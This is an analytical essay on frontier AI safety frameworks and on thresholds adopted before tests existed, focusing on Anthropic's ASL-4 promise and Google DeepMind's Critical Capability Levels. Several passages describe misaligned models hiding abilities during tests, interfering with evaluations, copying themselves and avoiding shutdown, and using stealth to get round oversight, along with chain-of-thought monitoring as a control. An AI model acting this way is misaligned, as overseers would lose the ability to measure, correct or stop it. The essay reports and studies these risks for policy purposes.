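# Capability thresholds adopted before any evaluation exists to detect them

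## How a capability threshold works, and what is missing when no test exists

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer describes how it will look for dangerous abilities in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks cover the same few dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research by doing much of it themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described an early version of the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR asked each developer to state what level of ability it could handle safely with its existing protections, and when continuing without better ones would be too dangerous.

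The first framework was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on September 19 of that year. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025.

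Nine of those twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards become necessary. Developers adopted some of these thresholds before anyone had a test for whether a model had reached them, and promised to build the test later. Such a threshold can have almost no effect or can amount to a ban on further work, depending on what else the developer wrote.

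### The parts of an if-then commitment

Capability thresholds are used in if-then commitments. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches the threshold, and to delaying or halting the work if it can't. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, details one such commitment. Its threshold is the ability to advise a malicious amateur so well that the amateur would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The notes describe the amateur as a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and define a substantial chance as above, say, 10%. The safeguards must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice out of the model, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain its weights, the files from which anyone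 could run it. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not deploy the model, or even store it.

Developers need a test to determine whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers the safeguards. The ideal test would be to give amateurs the model and some equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody is going to do that. Evaluators can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, but these are slow and expensive. In 2024 most evaluators relied on much cheaper tests, such as sets of biology and chemistry questions, though answering these is easier than making a weapon.

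The fourth part is a rule for what the developer does when the test result is ambiguous or when there is no test. METR's list of nine elements common to the frameworks has no separate heading for this rule, and readers usually have to work it out from the wording of the promise.

Developers care about harm, so they could set thresholds on risk directly, as aviation regulators do. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered this approach but found estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help decide where to set them. They would use the amount of computing power used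 in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability is still only a proxy for harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors that also affect how much harm an ability can do, such as who the likely attackers are.

Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds to risk thresholds because capability is easier to evaluate than risk. Without a test, a capability threshold lacks that advantage but still has the drawbacks of using capability as a proxy for risk.

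### When a part is missing

Any of the first three parts can be missing, and the consequences depend on which one is. If there are tests but no threshold, the developer learns something about its model but has not committed to act on it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which continues to test for cyberattack capabilities although no result would oblige it to add safeguards.

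If a developer has no safeguard ready when it finds that its model has crossed a threshold, it has to halt or improvise, and halting is most expensive once the product is finished. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. It found that companies tend to promise to develop mitigations but seldom specify them in advance. The median framework earned 18% of the available marks.

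Without a test, nobody can tell whether the "if" has come true. The lack of a test is not in itself a sign of negligence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the threshold before the test in the normal order of work, and it is hard to see how anyone could design a test for an ability that nobody had yet described. The Carnegie primer counts this order as a benefit, since a written threshold gives test designers something definite to aim at. But designing the test is much harder than writing the threshold. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *The current state of RSPs*, reviewed the three leading companies' frameworks and concluded that good tests are hard to design in advance even when everyone agrees which abilities are dangerous. The thresholds therefore remain general descriptions.

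### Ruling in and ruling out

Even a finished test may be able to rule a model in or rule it out, but not both. Ruling a model in means showing that it has the dangerous ability, while ruling it out means showing with enough confidence that it is below the threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that present methods can show that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the right way to draw it out. Their best evidence is a test that greatly underestimated a model. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of flaw. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it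 exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) argues that a model that fails today's tests is probably safe, while a model that passes may still not be dangerous. This conflicts less than it seems to with the reverse view described above, because Righetti has in mind tests that are far easier than the real task. A model that cannot troubleshoot a laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide an amateur through making a whole weapon, and a model that can may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Barnett and Thiergart's point about effort applies to easy tests as well, so a failure is evidence of safety only if the evaluators tried hard to make the model succeed. On Righetti's account, showing that a model is dangerous would take a much more demanding trial, in which amateurs with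 $50,000 each would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Righetti worried that AI could become dangerous before anyone had built a test convincing enough to justify costly action.

Complete certainty is not possible in either case. According to the Carnegie primer, it will probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous ability. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the awareness and stealth it would need to work secretly against its developer. One of their counterarguments is that observing a model's behavior from outside cannot, on its own, give the assurance that a high-stakes release would require. An ability can therefore only be ruled out to some standard, which somebody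 has to choose.

Developers try to make up for this with a warning-sign evaluation, a test set to trigger somewhat below the threshold so that there is still time to act. METR recognized in 2023 that a test sensitive enough to pick up early signs may give false alarms constantly. The approach also assumes that weaker forms of an ability reliably appear before the dangerous form, an assumption Barnett and Thiergart reject. And without a way to measure the threshold itself, nobody can tell how far below it the test triggers.

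### The rule for uncertain cases

Amazon promises in its framework to apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed one of its thresholds, so the company may proceed unless a model is shown to be dangerous. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead agree to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Policy researchers also differ on who must prove what. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", though they admit that developers cannot yet produce all of it.

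With a good test, the choice between these rules makes only a small difference. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 30% chance that a new model is over the threshold. A test flags 80% of models that are over it and wrongly flags 10% of those that are not. If the developer follows the test, a dangerous model goes ahead in 6% of cases (0.30 × 0.20) and the developer needlessly stops a safe one in 7% (0.70 × 0.10). Without the test, the choice of rule alone decides whether the model goes ahead.

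| Situation (invented figures) | A dangerous model goes ahead | The developer stops a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer follows the test | 6% of cases | 7% of cases |
| No test, "proceed unless shown dangerous" | 30% | 0% |
| No test, "stop unless shown safe" | 0% | 70% |

Under the first rule, the threshold has no effect, because no one can show that a model is dangerous and so every model proceeds. Under the second rule, the same threshold stops every model, including the seven in ten that are harmless.

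With no test, stopping every model is the better policy if releasing one that is over the line does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as stopping one that is not (0.70 ÷ 0.30). A model that the test clears still has about a 9% chance of being over the line, so acting on the result is better than stopping everything only if a wrong release does less than 10.5 times as much harm as a needless stop. Someone who thinks a wrong release is a hundred times worse should hold back even the models that this test clears. Whether 9% counts as "shown safe" again depends on how the rule is written.

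A rule to stop need not end the work if the safeguards exist. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution and released the models. They could follow the strict rule without halting because they had safeguards to apply. Where both the test and the safeguards are missing, the same rule leaves a halt as the only option, and developers will be strongly tempted to reinterpret it.

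The choice of rule also affects whether anyone builds the test. A developer that must stop unless it can show safety has a strong commercial reason to build a test that could clear its models. That reason disappears if the developer may proceed until someone demonstrates danger, because it can already launch its product and a test result might prevent that.

If the framework doesn't state the rule, whoever applies it has to rely on their own opinions. Stein-Perlman uses a check called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe. In this test, another company adopts the policy and hands it to someone who thinks the worries are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still get that person to behave safely, or at least make it obvious if they don't. A threshold with no test and no stated rule fails this check because the doubter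 can judge every model to be below the threshold.

### Three kinds of promise to build the test

A developer that adopts a threshold without a test usually promises that the test will follow. The promise's value to outsiders depends on whether they could tell if the developer broke it.

Some promises depend on an event, such as "before training the next level". Anthropic made one in 2023 when it promised to define the next level's tests in advance. The coding company Magic also made one when it said it would develop detailed tests for its thresholds before deploying frontier coding models. The developer breaks such a promise if the event happens before the test exists. Outsiders can see a product release, so they can check Magic's promise by looking for the tests on release day, although Magic has some say over which of its models count as "frontier". Outsiders normally can't see a training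 run start, and may learn of it only months later from the report published with the finished model. If the event is itself a level of ability, someone needs a working test to know that it has occurred.

A promise with a date is much easier to check. Under the Seoul pledge, sixteen companies were to have their frameworks ready by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. METR found only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so outsiders could tell that at least four of the sixteen had still not met the pledge ten months after the deadline. But a date doesn't guarantee quality. A company can publish something thin on the last day, and readers then have to judge whether the new test could show that a model is above or below the threshold.

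The third kind of promise has no deadline. The AI developer xAI wrote that it planned to add further thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but did not say when. OpenAI's Research Categories, introduced in April 2025 for dangers whose threat models or tests it is still developing, are also of this kind. Delay alone cannot break such a promise, because the company can always say it is still working on it. A reader can show that the company failed only if it drops the promise, or if other evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold before the test exists.

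A company can also drop any of these promises before it falls due. All twelve frameworks on METR's list allow for revision, and a company that changes a deadline before it passes has not technically missed it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. If a company publishes neither a log of its changes nor its reasons for them, outsiders have to save the old version and compare it with the new one to see what was promised.

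## September 2023: Anthropic promises to define the next level's tests in advance

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) described one level of danger above the company's models at the time and left the next level undefined. Anthropic promised to define that next level before it trained any model at the level it had described. The promise had no date, so its force depended on which event triggered it and what Anthropic had to have ready by then.

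### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

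The analogy does not hold at the higher levels, because the highest biosafety levels cover particular pathogens that exist today, whereas nobody had built an ASL-4 model. Anthropic acknowledged this and described its approach as "building the airplane while flying it". It expected any definition of the distant levels written in 2023 to be out of date soon, so it chose what it called iterative commitments. It would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, ASL-4 before it had ASL-3 models, ASL-5 before it had ASL-4 models, and so on.

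Even ASL-3 was only partly testable. For self-copying, Anthropic published five sample tasks, among them writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended computers and adding a feature to an open-source web program. Each task was meant to take an expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and would trigger the ASL-3 test by passing half the tasks. Anthropic called these tasks placeholders for the test it would run if it had to run one that day. It had no finished test for misuse. It was still consulting outside experts about which attacks to worry about, and planned to use that work to determine which abilities mattered and how to measure them. The ASL-4 promise was due when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, so the deadline depended partly on unfinished tests.

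### Four wordings of one promise

Anthropic made the promise in four places in the policy, and the wordings differ.

| Place in the policy | What Anthropic must have ready | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | A definition of ASL-4 | "by the time we reach ASL-3" |
| Initial commitments | ASL-4 evaluations | Before training continues past an ASL-3 trigger |
| Summary table | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations | Before training ASL-3 models |
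| ASL-3 containment measures | A definition of ASL-4 capabilities and protocols for warning-sign evaluations | Before training continues past an ASL-3 trigger |

Defining ASL-4 may have been the least demanding part of Anthropic's promise, although it sounds like all of it. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it used an ASL number primarily as the name of a set of safety measures, and only informally for the models that needed them. On that reading, it could have defined ASL-4 by listing safeguards, without writing any tests. But Anthropic also used the levels elsewhere to describe abilities, so other readings are possible. The deadline is also ambiguous, because a company might consider that it has reached ASL-3 when a model triggers the warning-sign test, or only when a model crosses the actual threshold, which is somewhat higher.

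The initial commitments set a much tighter deadline. Anthropic promised to have the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, meaning before it continued any training run that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. A run could start as usual, trigger those tests halfway through, and then have to stop until the ASL-4 tests were ready. In the summary table, Anthropic also promised to describe the capabilities that would make a model ASL-4. The most complete version of the promise, and the fairest one to hold the company to, is in the passage on containment measures, the protections Anthropic needed before it could train and store ASL-3 models. That passage requires both the description and the tests, and it requires Anthropic to pause training if it detects ASL-4 warning signs before it has the matching safeguards.

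None of the three tighter wordings required Anthropic to write the ASL-4 safeguards in advance. But in its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) said that it had not yet written the ASL-4 measures and committed to doing so before it reached ASL-3. It did not mention there that it had also promised tests. That November, Anthropic's chief executive said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that ASL-4 "must be rigorously defined by the time ASL-3 is reached". None of the policy's four wordings requires rigor or sets any other standard for the definition or the tests.

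### A first guess at ASL-4

Anthropic offered a guess at what ASL-4 might involve but warned that the final version would probably look quite different. A model might qualify if AI had become the main source of national security risk in a major area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A related criterion was that releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. A model might also qualify if it could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, although a determined human effort could still stop it. Finally, it might qualify if its weights would massively boost a malicious group's own AI research.

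Some of these descriptions are easier to turn into a test than others. Evaluators can set a model tasks in self-copying or AI research, and the five ASL-3 tasks show roughly how. But whether AI is the main source of risk in cybersecurity also depends on what attackers can do without it, so the answer could change even if the model stayed the same. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raised this objection when comparing the policy with British government guidance. It recommended an absolute limit instead, because the risk without AI is highly uncertain and may fluctuate.

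Anthropic also expected ASL-4 to be hard to test for. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developer intended, might understand enough about its situation to hide its abilities during a test. Evaluators then couldn't tell from a low score whether the model was unable to do the task or was holding back. Even if they measured a single model correctly, they might know little about what a large group of models could do together.

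A warning-sign evaluation offers some protection against concealment, because evaluators test the model while it is weaker and perhaps still unable to fool them. In Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a published conversation between two critics of the policy, Greenblatt suggested testing for the ability to interfere with evaluations. It is probably easier to find out whether a model can interfere than to prevent it from doing so. Testing for this ability would be a reasonable first component of an ASL-4 test, and Anthropic could have started on it before settling the rest of the definition.

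In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared for the British government, Anthropic said it had left ASL-4 undefined because the level was "too far from present systems." Yet in its policy, Anthropic saw a real risk that the next generation of models would qualify as ASL-3. The ASL-4 tests would be due at that point, so Anthropic might have had to produce them within one generation of models.

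### Testing every 4x, with a 6x buffer

A developer cannot test a model continuously during training, since serious tests take time and often require additional training to bring out the model's abilities. A model might therefore cross a threshold between two tests. To address this, Anthropic set the trigger well below the threshold and limited how far a model could develop before the next test.

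Anthropic measured the distance to the threshold in effective compute, roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in method. It promised a test at every fourfold increase and aimed to set the trigger at a sixth of the effective compute a model would need to reach the threshold.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The trigger is then at 100 units. In the worst case, evaluators test the model at 99 units and training goes on. The next test is due at 396 units (4 × 99), when the model is past the trigger but still about a third below the dangerous level. Training can continue while the evaluators work, as long as effective compute does not grow by another factor of 1.5.

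The scheme works because the buffer is larger than the interval between tests. With a buffer of only 3x, the trigger would be at 200 units, and a model just below it at 199 would not be tested again until 796, well past the threshold.

In the same example, the wording of the ASL-4 promise affects when Anthropic would need the ASL-4 tests. Under the strict version, it would need them as soon as a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, somewhere between 100 and 400 units. If "reaching ASL-3" means crossing the actual threshold, Anthropic could wait until 600. Amodei told the summit that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold each year. If effective compute grew at that rate from one model to the next, going from 100 to 600 units would take about ten months, so the looser reading could give Anthropic up to ten more months. Effective compute also rises when methods improve, which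 would shorten that time.

Anthropic could not know whether its buffer was really 6x, because that depended on how much effective compute produces a model that triggers the test and how much produces a dangerous one, and nobody had seen a dangerous one. It tried to approximate the buffer by making the test easy to trigger, so a model needed to pass only half the tasks, and one success in ten tries was enough to pass each. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a long commentary on the policy, that the plan assumes abilities grow smoothly with compute. If an ability appears suddenly, a model can be far below the trigger at one test and over the threshold at the next.

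The scheme also has no margin for a test that misses an ability. If the evaluators miss the warning signs at 396 units, they don't test again until 1,584, more than two and a half times the threshold. Anthropic accepted that no one could put a true upper limit on what a model can do. It promised to use close to its best methods for drawing out abilities, and to test every three months for gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools.

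Anthropic could not do the same calculation for ASL-4. It had not described the threshold, so it had no figure to use in place of the 600, and it had no test whose trigger it could set at a sixth of that figure. Anthropic could still have stopped at every fourfold increase, but its evaluators would have had no ASL-4 test to run. The ASL-3 trigger could not serve as a substitute unless someone knew how far apart the two levels were. If ASL-4 began at 2,400 units, its trigger would be at 400, and a model might reach the ASL-3 and ASL-4 triggers almost together. If ASL-4 began at 30,000, Anthropic would have had plenty of time. The policy contains no estimate of this distance.

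The strict deadline avoids this problem. Anthropic would have had the ASL-4 tests while the model was still below 400 units, which is under the ASL-3 threshold and therefore under ASL-4 wherever that level begins. So the scheme could extend one level at a time, but only if Anthropic stopped at each trigger until it had the next level's tests.

### Rule 2b and the stop

Anthropic set out numbered rules for what it would do when a test triggered. If it already had the next level's containment measures, it would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and study the model. If it concluded that the alarm was false (rule 2a), it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level (rule 2b), training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level in the policy and put its containment measures in place.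 If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic had already defined ASL-3, so the requirement to define the level would not have affected a model approaching it. The requirement to have the containment measures would have, because Anthropic had listed the ASL-4 definition and tests among those measures. A training run close to ASL-3 would therefore have had to wait for the ASL-4 tests. Together, the two passages required Anthropic to stop when a test was missing, which is the strict way to handle a threshold without one.

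Both requirements could have caused a long halt for a model approaching ASL-4. Anthropic might have had tests by then but no settled safeguards, since it had not clearly promised to write those in advance. It expected ASL-4 security to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". Anthropic took the possibility of a halt seriously enough to promise to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Vaniver singled out that promise for praise in *Vaniver’s thoughts on Anthropic’s RSP*, an early review on the forum LessWrong.

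However, Rule 2b applied only once a test had triggered. If Anthropic had trained far past ASL-3 without writing the ASL-4 tests, nothing could have triggered the rule at ASL-4. Preventing this depended on the earlier stop at the ASL-3 trigger, which Anthropic could end by deciding that the trigger was a false alarm. Mowshowitz worried that this would be far too easy and tempting, particularly for another company that copied the rules. But Mowshowitz also saw a problem with removing the option, because people who cannot cancel an alarm will try to avoid setting it off.

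Anthropic could also change the policy. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. These steps made changes deliberate and public, but Anthropic could still drop any particular promise. A later version kept general thresholds for ASL-4 but left out the warning-sign evaluations, as described in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

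### Could the undefined level wait?

The people who argued about the policy in late 2023 mostly agreed that it was incomplete. They disagreed about whether that was acceptable.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the policy, defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Many people were then calling for a pause in AI development, and Hubinger replied that they presumably had some condition in mind for ending it and should push companies and governments to write that condition into policies like Anthropic's. He also argued that companies would more readily accept strict rules that applied only to future models, because they would be giving up possible gains rather than existing ones.

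Hubinger's case for leaving gaps distinguishes two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, and Hubinger thought careful engineers could already do this reliably. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would ever try, and nobody knew how to do that well. Hubinger therefore wanted every policy to have "an explicitly empty hole" for the safety evaluations of models that might be able to take over. In the comments on the post, Hubinger added that a test written too early would evaluate the wrong thing.

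Anthropic had a good reason to leave part of ASL-4 undefined. It thought it would need an "affirmative case" that an ASL-4 model would not try to undermine its safety measures, and in 2023 nobody could make one. But warning-sign evaluations measure capability, which Hubinger said researchers could already do, so this reason does not explain why Anthropic left those out too. The policy also gave no clear condition for ending a pause at ASL-4. Anthropic could resume once it had defined the level and built the safeguards, and it would decide for itself what those were.

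Paul Christiano had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with the group now called METR, and Anthropic credited both with inspiring its own policy. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano counted the ASL-4 promise among the most valuable parts of Anthropic's policy. He described it as a duty to publish a definition and a test protocol, with board approval, before "scaling past ASL-3". Publication and board approval follow from Anthropic's procedure for changing the policy, but the deadline he gives is too late. It would let a company train models throughout the ASL-3 range before defining ASL-4, whereas the strict wordings would require the definition before the company entered that range.

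Christiano also put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". If that is right, Anthropic could define ASL-4 later, provided it stopped at the ASL-3 trigger until it had done so. Even so, Christiano asked for more clarity about ASL-4 or, if that was impossible, a procedure for deciding whether proposed tests and safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had said who would approve the definition but not the criteria they should use.

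Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, both called the missing level an IOU. Greenblatt was not very worried about ASL-3 models and thought Anthropic had postponed the most important questions, although this was "probably ok-ish". The policy supports Greenblatt's view of which questions mattered most if the main concern is AI systems escaping human control, because Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive on its own in the real world and placed that danger at ASL-4. But for readers more worried about terrorists with biological weapons, the serious danger starts at ASL-3, where Anthropic had written detailed safeguards.

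Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would work out ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, assuming that no model reached ASL-3 in that time, and Habryka roughly agreed. Habryka worried about the other 40%, in which the policy would have persuaded people to stop pressing Anthropic about dangerous AI, but the tests and safeguards would never appear. Greenblatt's answer was to withhold full endorsement until they did.

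Mowshowitz quotes a further objection from Habryka, that under the policy no finding about a model would by itself make Anthropic stop, because the company can always put the listed security measures in place and continue. This is only partly fair, because Anthropic did say it would stop if a test triggered and the safeguards were missing, and it expected the ASL-3 safeguards to be "difficult, binding constraints". Security that keeps out criminal hackers takes real work, and outsiders can to some extent probe it. The objection is much stronger against the ASL-4 promise, which Anthropic could have met with a page of loose criteria and a handful of tasks, judging for itself whether they were good enough.

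Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, wanted to replace Anthropic's approach with the risk management used in other dangerous industries. In *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Campos complained that Anthropic used words such as "unlikely" without saying whether it meant one in ten or one in a thousand. The self-copying test had exact pass marks for task scores, but Anthropic had not shown how much risk went with a given score. Campos also proposed that independent forecasters estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests triggered. Without the tests, the forecasters would first have had to guess where Anthropic would set the trigger.

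Campos was equally skeptical that a company could publish a modest first version and raise its ambitions later. Campos asked for an example from any industry of this happening within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes. The ASL-4 promise was better than a general intention to improve, because Anthropic had tied it to an event and backed it with a halt in training. But the halt would happen only if the promise was still in the policy when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, so Campos's doubt that companies follow through applies here too.

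Campos also objected to the "white knight clause", his name for a provision that lets a company break its own rules to stop a more reckless competitor from winning. He acknowledged that Anthropic's version was weaker than the one METR had suggested. Anthropic limited it to extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and promised to consult governments first. It also wrote that dangerous models at other companies would not justify dangerous models of its own. The ASL-4 promise was always more likely to be dropped through an ordinary amendment than through this clause.

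Mowshowitz, who also called ASL-4 an IOU, made the most practical suggestion, which was that at each level a company should set at least a firm upper limit for the level two above it. Models in 2023 were at ASL-2, so Mowshowitz wanted an immediate definition of ASL-4, or at least a list of signs that a model might already be there. Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4 was nearly such a list, but Anthropic had called it speculative and it bound nobody. Anthropic could have made the list binding until it had something better, and treated any model showing one of the signs as ASL-4. The list would have flagged some harmless models and missed some dangerous ones, but Anthropic would have had something to test against from the first day.

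In May 2024, Anthropic announced in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that it was working on an updated policy and would share it soon. In a review of Google DeepMind's new framework, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's policy still lacked definitions of the "all-important later levels" and that the lack of change was becoming worrying. OpenAI had at least written down its highest thresholds, though Mowshowitz thought they were too high.

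Anthropic was not late under the policy, which required it to define ASL-4 only when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests. It had not announced that any model had done so. The better reason to want the definition sooner is that Anthropic itself thought ASL-3 might become relevant within a year or two and ASL-4 security would take years of planning. Engineers can do some of that planning from a rough sketch, which Anthropic had provided, but they cannot know when the security has to be ready until someone defines ASL-4.

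## May 2024 to October 2026: deadlines set by date, and Google's levels for misaligned models

Anthropic had tied its promise to an event in its own training runs that outsiders could not see. In May 2024, companies set deadlines by date instead. Google DeepMind aimed to have its first safety framework in place by early 2025, and the Seoul pledge, made a few days later, gave sixteen companies until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish theirs. Google published on time in both cases, but a company can publish a framework before it has tests for the thresholds in it. Google had the most trouble with a danger it had at first left out, a model able to undermine human control.

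### Seven levels and a date

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), Google's term for capability thresholds. Two concern biological weapons, one covering help for amateurs with known agents and the other covering help for experts with new ones. Two concern cyberattacks, and two concern AI research. The lower AI research level describes a model that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading lab. The autonomy level describes a model that can acquire resources by itself and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware.

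Google promised to develop what it calls early warning evaluations for these levels. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, reported that Google's safety team had already built tests for dangerous abilities, with an emphasis on models acting as autonomous agents, and had tried them on the company's best models. Google still had to decide what score would mean that a model was getting close to a CCL. The team had begun to study this by estimating how close a model was to succeeding at tasks it still failed, and by asking expert forecasters to predict future abilities.

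Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic had chosen to test at every fourfold increase, with a trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. That trigger would have been too late on Google's schedule. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the trigger is at 100, a model tested at 99 units is not due for another test until 594, which leaves almost no time to prepare safeguards. Google promised an "adequate safety buffer", so it would have needed to set its triggers well below a sixth of the threshold, unless the three-month rule brought the next test forward.

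Stein-Perlman complained within days that the framework described Google's plans without committing the company to them. It often used the word "aim" but never used "commit." Google also did not say how it would test for the CCLs or which levels of security and deployment safeguards each CCL would require. The second omission was arguably worse, because even with a clear test result, nobody would have known which safeguards to apply. Google acknowledged this omission and listed the mapping as future work. Stein-Perlman thought the plans were reasonable and suspected that Google had rushed the document out ahead of Seoul.

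Google's closest thing to an if-then commitment covered a model that triggered the warning-sign evaluations before its safeguards were ready. Google wrote that it would then put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise evaluations. The second option meant that Google did not have to pause deployment or development after a warning, though building a better test might be a sensible response if the first one was crude.

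### What existed by February 2025

The Seoul deadline applied to publishing a framework, so a company could meet it with thresholds alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published theirs before they signed. The deadline mattered more for the others, and at least four of the sixteen signatories still had no framework ten months after it passed. A published framework did not guarantee tests. Magic, for example, had thresholds but had put off its detailed tests.

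On February 4, 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened, Google announced that it too had met its deadline. According to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company had implemented the framework in its "safety and governance processes" for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. Google had originally aimed to have the framework "fully implemented" by early 2025, but it did not repeat the word "fully" in the announcement.

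On the same day, Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which still described the tests in the future tense: "we will define a set of evaluations". Google may have carried the sentence over from the first version, but the framework did not show which CCLs had a working test in February 2025. It also replaced the earlier intervals of sixfold compute and three months with an intention to test "regularly".

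The evidence is much better for November 2025, when Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). By then Google had built the tests it promised in 2024, with warning-sign evaluations for every danger in the framework. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges from an older set, but it solved none of 13 from a newer set from start to finish. These results triggered the alert for the cyber CCL, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's had. Google judged that the model had not reached the CCL itself, but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

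### Two levels for a model that works against its overseers

The first version of the framework dealt mainly with people misusing AI. It mentioned misaligned AI only as a possible later addition that might need "new evaluations and control mitigations". Version 2.0 added this risk as deceptive alignment, which Google defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The same revision removed the autonomy level, which was close to Google's existing tests of autonomous agents. Google had not yet published any test for the deceptive alignment threshold it added.

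The new thresholds concern instrumental reasoning, or working out which steps would serve a goal. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when this ability gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company defined situational awareness as the "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting", and stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". At Level 2, the model has so much of both that the company "cannot detect or rule out" this danger even when monitoring the model's outputs, including its working notes.

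Google's safeguard for Level 1 was automated monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second system can read it and flag signs of a plan against the people in charge. Google considered this effective for Level 1 and meant to use it in deployments where a model could do serious damage. For Level 2, Google listed the safeguards as "Future work". The only relevant provision was a general one for models whose risks exceeded the available safeguards, under which Google's response "may involve" pausing deployment or further development.

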